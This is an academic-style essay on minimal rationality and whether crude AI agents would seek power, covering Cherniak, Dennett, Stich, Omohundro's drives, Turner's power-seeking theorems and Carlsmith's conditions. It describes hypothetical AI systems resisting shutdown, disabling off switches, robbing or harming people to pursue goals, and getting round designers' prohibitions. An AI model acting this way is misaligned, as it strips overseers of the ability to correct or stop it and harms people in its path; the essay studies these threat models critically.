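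The argument rests on the idea that we identify an attitude partly by its connections with others. Suppose a visitor claims to prefer tea to coffee but always orders coffee, pays extra for it and sends back tea. We would sooner conclude that the visitor has mixed up the two words than that they have a preference that affects nothing they do. On this view, interpreting people involves finding them largely rational, so we could not interpret them first and then discover that they were completely irrational.

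Cherniak accepts that we need to find a good deal of consistency, but thinks the example assumes perfect consistency. People often speak and act in ways that are best explained by circular preferences. This can happen because different situations bring different beliefs to mind, and a person may never consider the conflicting ones together.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), begins with a chess computer. Good chess computers were already too complex by then for an opponent to predict their moves from the physics of their circuits or from their programs. The opponent does better to ask what the best move would be for a player with the computer's information and the goal of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and calls anything whose behaviour it helps to explain and predict an intentional system. MacDermott and colleagues later proposed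 a measure of goal-directedness that quantifies this idea. The stance's predictions do not depend on whether the computer really has beliefs, and Dennett notes that an opponent who refuses to adopt the stance will lose to the computer.

In taking the stance, we assume that the agent is rational. If a mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right, we expect it to go for the cheese. We credit it with believing that there is a cat on the left and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, and we assume it draws the conclusion. Without that assumption, we could not rule out its doing "something utterly stupid", and attributing the beliefs would not help us predict what it does.

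Up to this point Dennett and Cherniak agree. But Dennett's observer begins by assuming that the system is optimally designed and lowers that estimate as flaws appear. Dennett accepts that every actual system is imperfect, but each imperfection makes prediction more cumbersome because the observer can no longer count on beliefs, desires and actions fitting together. Eventually the observer stops assuming rationality and predicts from the system's design. Dennett thus uses beliefs and desires to explain what a system gets right and leaves its lapses to engineers or physiologists.

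Dennett also asked what could guide our choice of a minimum standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the psychology of the particular creature. We know roughly which inferences people find easy, and expect those first. We also know that people reason better with beliefs they have in mind at the same moment. A trumpeter who is thinking both "I am playing the trumpet" and "if I play the trumpet, the landlord will be angry" ought to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If the trumpeter has not thought about the second belief for months, missing the conclusion is a much smaller failure. It is not a failure to miss a conclusion that would take longer than the life of the universe to reach.

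The minimum has some content but is not exact. No particular inference is clearly indispensable, except perhaps a few of the most obvious ones, and a creature fails to count as an agent only when too many inferences are beyond it. Cherniak regards this vagueness as harmless, since one can usefully warn a guest that an antique chair is fragile without measuring how much weight it will bear. The vagueness is a bigger problem for AI systems, because Cherniak's answer relies on knowledge of what people find easy, which may be a poor guide to what a machine finds easy.

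Idealisation is common in science and often harmless. Physicists get nearly the right answers when they treat gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres. Cherniak thinks ideal rationality is often closer to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials released, because people may do no better than chance at finding the best action on hard problems. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994), a response to Cherniak's later book on the subject, similarly distinguishes idealisations that only simplify quantities and can be reversed from degenerate ones that cannot be reversed.

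### Stich's objections

The philosopher Stephen Stich argues that Dennett misdescribes what we do when people make mistakes. Stich (2011), *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. Dennett's observer would first look for an odd belief or desire, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat. Actual customers assume that the boy is not yet very good at sums. They explain the mistake by what he believes and how he reasons, although Dennett thought explanations of this kind could not account for mistakes.

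The excuses people accept show the same thing. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer who fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. The data on Oscar's desk logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a danger sign. But seeing the implication required a theorem that a mathematician proved only six months after the accident, so nobody would blame Oscar for missing it. Otto, a junior colleague, had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. Otto says that he had memorised the rule, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect a hidden motive or doubt that he saw the light. An ideally rational believer would have made neither mistake, but people ordinarily treat the two cases very differently because Oscar's inference was much harder than Otto's.

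Experiments have found lapses that fall between these two. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes one in which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked. Participants had to say which masks to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, because only these could break the rule. Five of 128 university students got it right. The most common mistakes were choosing both cards with a visible circle and choosing only the one with a circle on the left.

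These students understood the question, wanted to answer it and defended their answers, so it would be strange to deny that they had beliefs about the cards. Stich concludes that having beliefs does not require full rationality. Sosa and Galloway (2000) argue in *Man the rational animal?* that a close look at the exact results of such experiments casts doubt on the philosophical conclusions others draw from them. The same research offers one reason for caution, because 22 of 24 people answered correctly when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, although the logic is the same. People who fail with circles can often make the inference in a familiar setting. This fits Cherniak's condition well, since it requires some of the useful inferences but does not specify which ones.

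Dennett's further reason to expect rationality from living things is natural selection. If it has shaped the inhabitants of a distant planet, we can assume that they mostly respond suitably to their surroundings, and can start attributing beliefs and desires to them. Stich replies that selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, which need not be sound reasoning. Laboratory rats that receive a dose of radiation after eating food with an unusual taste will avoid that taste afterwards, even if the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The food did not make them ill, and Stich suspects that the foods rats learn to avoid in the wild are often harmless too. But a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food, and eating a poisonous one may kill it. Training an AI system similarly favours whatever scores well, so it could also instil useful habits that are not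 sound inferences. The language model that kept fetching a key after researchers had removed the locked door may have had such a habit.

On a softer reading of Dennett's position, we start with an ideally rational system and then specify how a particular person falls short of it, for example in memory or arithmetic. Dennett was ambivalent about this reading. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett compared setting a permissible level of error to adding a chess rule that allows up to k illegal moves in a game. Dennett later granted that we use what we have learned about human weaknesses to correct our predictions, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of rational norms.

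Stich prefers the softer reading but would drop the norms, which he finds obscure. No theory of rationality we have settles whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly on its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty. In Stich's own account, we understand others by their similarity to ourselves. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state like the one that would lead us to say "It is raining." We hesitate to attribute beliefs to others only when they make mistakes that we cannot imagine making ourselves.

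These objections are much stronger against the demand for perfect rationality than against Cherniak's argument. Cherniak also thinks that beliefs and desires can explain ordinary mistakes, and that easy inferences count for more than hard ones. Cherniak's and Stich's accounts will nearly always agree about people, because people resemble one another and are all minimally rational, but they could disagree about a machine. Suppose a system usually takes steps that bring about some result, but chooses them through inferences no human would make. Stich's account would leave us unsure what, if anything, the system believed. It would still be bringing about the result, so our difficulty in describing it would be no reason to think it safe.

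### Counting irrational minds

The forum post *Most Minds are Irrational* (Manheim, 2024) argues that almost all possible minds fail basic requirements of rationality, which seems to contradict the whole argument. Its simplest case concerns preferences. Someone who prefers a chocolate bar to two dollars, but will sell the bar for one dollar, loses a dollar with each round of trades and can continue until the money runs out. Economists call this a money pump. To avoid such losses, an agent's preferences must not form a cycle.

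Suppose that an agent has a preference between every two of k items. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each can go either way, which gives 2 to the power k(k − 1)/2 possible patterns. A pattern is free of cycles only if it amounts to a ranking from best to worst, and k items can be ranked in k! ways (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). With three items there are eight patterns, and the two that go round in a circle are irrational. The share without a cycle then falls quickly:

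| Items | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | 0.00001% |

The arithmetic is correct and compatible with Cherniak's argument, because the table counts only perfectly consistent patterns. A single cycle among three items excludes an agent that ranks everything else sensibly. An observer could still predict nearly all of that agent's choices, including those between any two items in the cycle. Even random patterns are less chaotic than one might infer from the last column. In a random pattern over ten items, 75 per cent of the sets of three are free of cycles on average. The share of fully consistent patterns is tiny because all 120 sets must be free of cycles.

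Cherniak's claim is about agents, and a system below the minimal standard would not be an agent. The claim could therefore be true even if almost every possible system fell below that standard, just as English sentences can be meaningful even though nearly all strings of letters are gibberish.

The result also depends on what one chooses to count, as Manheim acknowledges. If we had started with rankings instead of arbitrary patterns, every agent would have been rational by definition. The choice of what to count also matters in chess. Using Claude Shannon's estimate of 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game, Manheim puts the share of perfect players at around one in 10⁶⁰. But perfect play is a very demanding standard. A commenter on the post relays an objection from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that a player rated 1,800 pursues the goal of winning better than one rated 1,000,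 although neither is perfect. The commenter replies that most possible chess programs would still do little to win, even by this looser standard. A program that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 255 against other amateur programs and only occasionally beats some of the worst.

None of these figures is the probability that an actual AI system is irrational. Developers train systems to score well at something and discard those that don't, rather than picking them at random from everything a computer could do. Manheim notes that this selection makes a trained chess program much better than a random one, but warns against confusing the score used in training with the goal people had in mind.

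### From some rationality to concern

To get from minimal rationality to worries about a particular AI system, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Every agent is at least minimally rational.
2. This AI system is an agent.
3. A minimally rational agent will protect itself, acquire resources or seek power over long periods when doing so serves its goals.
4. Therefore this system will do these things when they serve its goals.

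Cherniak's argument supports only the first step. That step follows from what it means to explain behavior by beliefs and desires, so it cannot show that a particular machine has them, just as the definition of "widow" cannot show that a particular woman has lost her spouse. Cherniak also presents minimal rationality as a necessary condition for having beliefs, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. A chatbot's statement that it wants to survive is also weak evidence that it has beliefs and desires. On the assent theory of belief, affirming something is enough for believing it, but Cherniak rejects that theory because such beliefs need not guide any other action.

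Dennett's definition makes the second step much easier to establish. If an agent is anything we can usefully predict from goals and beliefs, many AI systems qualify, and so does a chess computer from 1971. But then the third step is false. A chess computer is far more than minimally rational at chess, and being unplugged would keep it from winning, yet it does nothing to stay plugged in. The beliefs we attribute to it concern the board and perhaps its opponent. Classifying a system as an agent is therefore less informative about its dangers when the definition is broader.

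The third step is also flawed because Cherniak's condition requires an agent to take only "some" of the actions that suit its goal. Suppose the system in the earlier example, which has a year-long project, knows that its operators plan to switch it off next month. It answers messages, corrects errors and orders supplies, all of which suit its goal, but it never does anything about the shutdown. This system easily meets the minimal condition, because the condition does not specify which suitable actions an agent must take. It could continue this way indefinitely without making a long plan. Long plans require capacities that minimal rationality does not include, such as keeping track of distant steps.

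In this example, though, the system misses an easy conclusion. "If they switch me off, the project will fail" and "they are going to switch me off" together imply that the project will fail, and the inference has the same form as the one about the rain and the dam. If we should expect easy inferences first, even a modest reasoner might draw this one, provided that it has both beliefs and considers them together. To prevent the shutdown, the system would also have to find a way to do it, carry it out, and have no stronger desire to let the operators decide. Acquiring resources over many months would require even more.

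Rationality alone does not make an agent want power. Stich quotes a later paper in which Dennett gives rough rules for attributing desires to a system. Under these rules, systems that evolved naturally want to survive and reproduce, and hence want "food, security, health, sex, wealth, power, influence" and whatever helps to get them. These desires come from biological needs rather than from rationality. Nobody bred the chess computer for its ability to survive, and we can predict its moves without supposing that it wants to survive. An AI system might still come to value power as a means to something else, as Bostrom argues, but that claim needs a separate defence.

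The missing premise is that the suitable actions the AI system in question takes include ones that preserve it or increase its power, and that it takes them reliably enough, and for long enough, to do harm. One could defend this by arguing that such actions help with so many goals that even a crude agent will come across them, or that crude agents tend to become less crude. Both are claims about how AI systems behave or develop, and neither follows from the meaning of the word "agent".

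## The view that a little rationality is enough for concern

Anyone who worries about even a crude agent has to explain why it would try to protect itself or gain power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that harmless goals give AI systems reasons to do both, and the reasoning is so easy that almost any system with a goal might manage it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later supplied what looks like mathematical support in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that agents with very different ways of making decisions, some of them hardly rational, tend to stay alive across the goals one could give them.

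### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro uses the word "drive" for a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. A drive in this sense requires no feeling or animal instinct. It arises because survival, resources and the other means that Bostrom later listed are useful for reaching goals.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It has a reason to rob a bank, because the money would pay for chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to resist being made to play checkers, because it would then play less chess. The designers did not program these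 motives, but they included nothing to counter them, since the robot's goal gives no weight to anything except chess.

Omohundro (2016) shortens the argument for self-protection further in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If you want to play good chess, and you can't play once you are switched off, you should try to stay on. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to his friends.

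Stuart Russell, who also worked on bounded optimality, makes the same point in Scientific American with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. It needs even less foresight than the chess robot because it has to look only a few minutes ahead, so a short planning horizon would not make it safe.

The robot has to combine only two beliefs, which is the kind of easy inference Cherniak would expect an agent to make first. Omohundro therefore applies the drives to "any system which is trying to accomplish something", including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He excludes only what he calls perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems.

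The inference is easy only for a system that already has the relevant beliefs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, raises this objection using an ordinary chess program, which searches only chess positions. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, knows about roboticists, banks and its own plug, and that knowledge contributes as much to the danger as its reasoning does.

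Some who share Omohundro's worry state this condition themselves. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that almost any intelligence will want more resources if it understands its environment, and its own place there, well enough. This condition is demanding, because a system has to recognise that it is a machine that people can and may switch off, and know of something it could do about that. The objection has less force against language models, because their training text contains plenty about computers and off switches, and probably Omohundro's own argument.

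*AI prediction case study 5*, which reviews Omohundro's thesis as a forecast, distinguishes the weaker claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. The review finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim. The chess robot shows how a simple goal can lead to theft and violence, but worrying about every system with a little rationality would require the stronger claim.

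### Systems with limited resources

The chess robot is fully rational, which no real system can be, but Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, expects designers to get as close as their resources allow. His example is Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 each, and many of the incoming rockets are too inaccurate to hit anything. If a rocket has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 million of damage, the expected damage is $50,000, which is less than the $100,000 cost of intercepting it, so the system should let it fall. Designers who ignored such calculations would waste money or lives. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, adds that military and economic pressures are speeding up the development of autonomous systems.

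Omohundro models the systems designers can build by imagining a fully rational designer who chooses the best program for a limited machine, much as in bounded optimality. He calls the result a "rationally shaped" system. With almost no computing power, the best program does the same thing whatever happens. With a little more, it reacts to what it senses, and with more still, it learns, remembers, deliberates and eventually reasons about its own reasoning. Omohundro concludes that such systems still have all the drives if they are powerful enough. Weaker ones may at first be unable to act fully on the drives, but he expects them to improve themselves until they can.

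In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), Omohundro makes the bolder claim that the drives apply to bounded systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones. His evidence includes insects, which expertly avoid predators even though their responses are fixed in advance.

But an insect flees because natural selection eliminated insects that didn't, not because it works out that being eaten would interfere with its goals. A system that merely reacts will protect itself if the process that shaped it rewarded self-protection, and otherwise it probably won't. The insect example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a system can have a drive without being able to reason its way to one. Whether a crude AI system has a drive to protect itself depends on its training.

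Omohundro also thought limited rationality could be used to make AI systems safer. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems, says that rationally shaped systems have the "same drives as fully rational systems", but that designers can constrain them and so create safety by "controlled irrationality".

How well a constraint works depends on how good the system is at getting round it. In the 2012 paper, designers try to stop the chess robot from robbing people at cash machines by making it averse to coming within ten feet of the machines, so it robs people from ten feet away. When they make it averse to stealing, it looks for ways to take money that don't count as stealing. The robot needs little reasoning to see that money is useful but much more to find a way past each new prohibition, so the same prohibitions might restrain a less capable robot quite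 well.

### People as evidence

People are far from perfectly rational, and many fail Wason and Johnson-Laird's card test, yet they seek power and have built empires. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses this against the idea that the limits of computation will keep AI systems harmless. Some planning problems, such as finding perfect supply lines, are so hard that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But supply lines only have to be good enough, and a satisficer can find those. Turner points out that in 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win, and that the difficulty of finding perfect supply lines to North America would have been a poor reason to rule it out.

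The example shows that an agent can be very dangerous while falling well short of perfect rationality, but not that a little rationality is enough. People have much more than a little, since they can pursue a plan for decades and get thousands of others to help.

It is also hard to tell how much of people's interest in power comes from reasoning, because evolution gave them a fear of death and an appetite for status before anyone worked out their uses. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from the same online supplement, answers that a survival instinct is just one way to stay alive. An AI system would have to preserve itself in some other way, because "you can't fetch coffee when you're dead", and the danger comes from that self-preservation, not the instinct. This is a good reply to the claim that machines without instincts must be harmless. But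 it also suggests that people are a misleading guide to how little rationality is needed, since fear makes a person run from a fire without reasoning, while a machine without fear must either acquire a similar habit in training or work out that it should escape.

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory. Few people could name a final goal from which the rest of their aims follow. Someone who wants a promotion may want it for the money or the respect, or may never have thought about why. Such an ambition fits a theory of means and ends only loosely.

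### The theorem about optimal agents

The mathematical argument is based on how many goals each choice would serve, not on what happens inside the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) began with perfectly rational agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state. The reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, represents the agent's goal.

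They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and V(s, R) is the greatest total reward available from state s when later rewards count for less. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less they count. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

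Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead agent stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average of a single random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. By the same reasoning, an agent that can settle in any of 99 states has a power of 0.99.

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal behavior for most reward functions is to keep a range of options available. Many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. An agent that is shut down or destroyed stays in one state, while an agent that survives can reach many, so a randomly chosen reward function is more likely to have its best state among those many.

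### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal. In their main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The agent's goal gives these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals.

The theorem applies to any decision procedure that is retargetable, which means that changing its goal can move its choice to other outcomes. More exactly, let P(death | u) be the probability that the agent dies when its utilities are u, and P(survival | u) the probability that it survives. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if there is a fixed way of swapping utilities between outcomes, φ (phi), such that:

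if P(death | u) > P(survival | u), then P(survival | φ(u)) > P(death | φ(u))

An agent that always goes left, whatever its utilities, does not qualify because no swap will change its mind.

For an agent that always picks the best outcome, the proof is a matter of counting:

1. Take a goal that makes the agent die, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple.
2. Swap the utilities of death and the cherry. The cherry is now worth 10, so the agent goes right.
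3. Go back to the original goal and swap death and the apple instead. The apple is now worth 10, so the agent again goes right.
4. Do the same with the only other fatal goal, which is 10 for death, 0 for the cherry and 5 for the apple. This gives two more goals that make the agent go right.
5. All four of the new goals are different. Goals that lead to survival therefore outnumber fatal ones by four to two.

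The general theorem works the same way. If n different swaps each turn every goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and no two results are the same, then at least n times as many goals favour survival as favour death. If going right leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many goals favour going right. Turner describes this as a tendency that grows with the power at stake.

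Turner and Tadepalli prove that any decision procedure meets the condition if it depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Such procedures include the Boltzmann rule, satisficing and quantilizing, which means picking at random from the top few per cent of options. Another researcher had proposed quantilizing as a safer alternative to maximising. Even an agent that always chooses the worst outcome meets the condition.

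### Every rule has the same average

The theorem gives less support than it seems to for the view that a little rationality is enough. Noisy agents and satisficers show the same tendency as perfectly rational ones, but Turner and Tadepalli's list of retargetable procedures also includes one that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random.

The following table gives each agent's chance of survival. Each column with a value for death covers two of the six goals, because the cherry and the apple can swap values. The satisficer here picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The last column is a further calculation based on the paper's example.

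| How the agent chooses | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Random outcome | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the goals favour survival for the optimal, Boltzmann, satisficing and worst-outcome agents. This is a slip for the satisficer, for which two of the six goals favour survival and four are ties. The theorem still holds because ties don't count in its comparison and no goal favours death.

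The averages agree because the agent always picks one of the three outcomes. Suppose a rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b and the one worth 0 with probability c, so that a + b + c = 1. Death is worth 10 under a third of the goals, 5 under another third and 0 under the rest, so the average probability of dying is (a + b + c)/3, or one-third. An agent that draws two outcomes at random (possibly the same one twice) and keeps the better one has probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, while a perfect agent has 1, 0 and 0. Averaged over the goals, both survive two-thirds of the time.

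This works for any decision rule that responds only to the utilities of outcomes, not to whether they involve a ghost or a cherry. The average survival rate depends only on the share of outcomes that are survivable, so rationality cannot produce it. Rationality does affect which goals the agent survives under. A perfectly rational agent dies only when its goal ranks death highest, while the random chooser dies a third of the time under any goal.

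### What planning adds

All the agents in the table can reach whatever outcome they pick. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Their random chooser does the second, which takes quite a lot of competence even though the destination is arbitrary.

A larger version of the Pac-Man example, which is not in the paper, shows how much this ability matters. Suppose one outcome lies to the left and 99 lie to the right. A planner that picks an outcome by any of the rules in the table and then heads for it goes right 99 per cent of the time, averaged over all reassignments of the utilities. An agent that moves at random goes right 50 per cent of the time, however many outcomes lie in each direction.

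Now suppose an agent plans with probability q and otherwise moves at random. Its chance of going right is:

0.99q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.49q

This is 0.549 at q = 0.1 and 0.745 at q = 0.5. Any amount of planning tilts the agent towards the side with more outcomes, in proportion to the amount. The lack of a minimum threshold is the part of the view that the model supports.

However, an agent that plans only a little is only slightly more likely to go right than left. If it plans a tenth of the time, it goes right at most 55 per cent of the time, even if a million outcomes lie there. An agent that never plans goes right half the time, and nobody would call that power-seeking. Showing that this small difference is enough for concern would require something more, such as evidence that it does serious harm.

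Gaining power in the real world usually takes more than one move, which is harder for a weak planner. Suppose the 99 outcomes lie behind ten choices in a row, each between two options, and a single wrong turn leads to the remaining outcome. If the agent's goal lies among the 99, and it plans each choice separately with probability q and otherwise picks at random, it gets through with probability ((1 + q)/2)¹⁰. Out of a thousand agents, about one would succeed if they always moved at random, two or three if they planned a tenth of the time, 56 if they planned half the time, and about 600 if they planned nine-tenths of the time. Agents with q = 0.1 still succeed about two and a half times as often as random ones, but success is rare unless q is high. Agents that can undo their mistakes would do better.

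### Which goals count

These averages weight every reassignment of the utilities equally. The theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, since it only counts goals, but any prediction about an actual system does. In the Pac-Man example, hardly any designer would choose a goal that ranks death first, yet it counts as much as one that ranks the cherry first.

The assumption of equal weights can also be wrong in a way that makes AI safer. Let w be the probability that the agent's goal is best served by an outcome on the right. If the agent always aims for its best outcome when it plans, it goes right with probability 0.5 + (w − 0.5)q. Equal weights give w = 0.99 and the same formula as before. If developers managed to give half the probability to goals best served on the left, such as finishing a job and shutting down, planning would not change how often the agent goes right. With w = 0.2, a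 better planner would go right less often than a worse one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their measure of power. If the only reward function under consideration rewards death and nothing else, death counts as the state with the most power. They reply that most ways of shuffling rewards between states still favour keeping options open. This is correct, and it would support the prediction if developers or training picked goals by shuffling. Philosophers have raised wider objections to the theorems, but even without those, anyone applying the theorems to a particular AI system needs a reason to think that its goal resembles a typical one from the shuffled set.

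The kind of options an agent chooses between also matters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. An agent that picks its first action by the reward for that action alone will choose a fatal one under about four-fifths of the reassignments. The theorem then implies a tendency towards death, because more of the actions are fatal than safe. An agent that chooses between situations a thousand steps later will usually climb down, because it could reach far fewer of those situations if it died. Both agents might be perfectly rational within their horizons. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind less worrying, but also less useful.

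### Why stronger training might strengthen the tendency

Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to appear as training methods improve, and do not claim that the weakest agents are dangerous. They reason that better methods should be more retargetable. A useful method can train an agent to do many different tasks, such as cleaning a room or winning a game, depending on what its developers reward. If changing the reward can move the agent from one outcome to another, the method has the flexibility that the theorem requires.

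*Montezuma's Revenge* is a hard game for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room. It never encounters a reward placed outside that room, so the reward cannot affect what it learns, and no reassignment of rewards will make DQN leave.

A somewhat better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains a key. If this algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards will make the agent leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, published in 2021, can explore much more of the game and records how to return to places it has found. It should therefore be even more retargetable, because many more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it.

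Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to shutdown. In 2022 they thought training an agent to complete a task was safe, because agents at the time could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They thought agents would need to be "sufficiently intelligent" before a change of reward could lead them to outcomes that require power.

Extending the theorem to real systems requires that different rewards give a trained agent different internal goals, much as changing the reward circuits in a person's brain would presumably change that person's priorities. The paper labels this step as speculation. Turner has argued separately that a trained agent need not end up pursuing its reward, since reward changes the agent's tendencies during training but doesn't settle what it will aim for in a new situation. The paper also leaves open how to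 apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, conditions that roughly describe the real world.

If the comparison between algorithms is right, the tilt can be zero even for a system that is clearly more than minimally rational. DQN learned to play many other Atari games well, but in this one it never found the way out of the first room, so it showed no tendency to leave.

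## The view that specific capacities for long-term pursuit are needed

DQN stayed in the first room because it lacked one particular ability, which was exploring far enough to find a reward outside. Power-seeking may depend on particular abilities in the same way, so that a system without one of them won't seek power however well it does at other things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works this idea out in an essay of February 2025, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

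The essay gives seven conditions for "going rogue", meaning seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Four concern how the system makes and carries out plans, two concern what it cares about, and one concerns whether the attempt is worth making. They apply to the usual case, where an AI system wants power as a means to something else. Carlsmith allows that a system might instead come to value power for its own sake, because gaining it was useful during training. He sets this aside because it depends on a specific guess about what training instils. The conditions are therefore meant for the danger that instrumental convergence describes, and a system could be dangerous in other ways without meeting them.

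### Planning and following through

The most basic condition is that the system can plan, meaning it can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry out the one it chooses. A thermostat cannot do this, because it responds to the temperature without comparing courses of action. Planning ability ranges from comparing a handful of moves to comparing elaborate schemes using a detailed model of the world.

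Planning must also drive what the system does. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words based on their predicted effects. People often act without planning too, as when they pull a hand away from a hot stove. Planning can govern a system to varying degrees, but Carlsmith requires only that it drive the behaviour in the case at hand. A system that runs mostly on habit could therefore still meet this condition when it matters.

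The system must also be coherent enough to carry out the plan it has chosen. Someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon gives up lacks this coherence, at least about exercise. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on AI agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe typical lapses in language models, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting away from the assigned goal. Coherence is a matter of degree, and longer plans need more of it. An agent that makes different mistakes on every attempt, and so has high error-incoherence, may not be coherent enough for a long plan.

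The fourth condition is that the system's search includes a plan for seeking power. A chess program doesn't meet this condition, because it searches only over moves on the board. Whether a search includes a particular plan is closer to a yes-or-no matter than knowledge of the world, which comes in degrees. A system may also know that power is useful but never consider seeking it.

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons an agent may never have considered a harmful action. An honest employee who has never thought of embezzling money would reject the idea at once if it came up, whereas a person without a conscience who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour would gladly do it. The second kind of oversight is a poor basis for safety, because it relies on a very intelligent system continuing to overlook an option it would take if it noticed it.

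### The earlier pair of conditions

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), used a shorter list. It concerned systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to work out how to reach their objectives and then act on the result. They also have strategic awareness, which means that model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if it got more computing power, or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could.

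Both properties come in degrees, and a system can have one without the other. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but models nothing beyond the Go board. A language model that only writes plans for other people lacks agentic planning, however much it knows about power. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a system plans. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, follows complex strategies over long games, but it may not represent their long-term consequences in anything like the way a planner does.

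The 2025 list in effect divides agentic planning into three conditions, because a system may be able to plan but not act on its plans, or may begin a plan and abandon it. Strategic awareness becomes part of the fourth condition, which also requires the system to consider seeking power. The larger change is that the 2025 list also covers the system's goals. The 2021 definition of agentic planning left open whether the objectives were long-term, so a system that planned very well for the next ten minutes, but had no goals beyond that, could have both agentic planning and strategic awareness. The 2021 report discussed how far into the future objectives extend separately, but Carlsmith later judged that some of his earlier work had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague.

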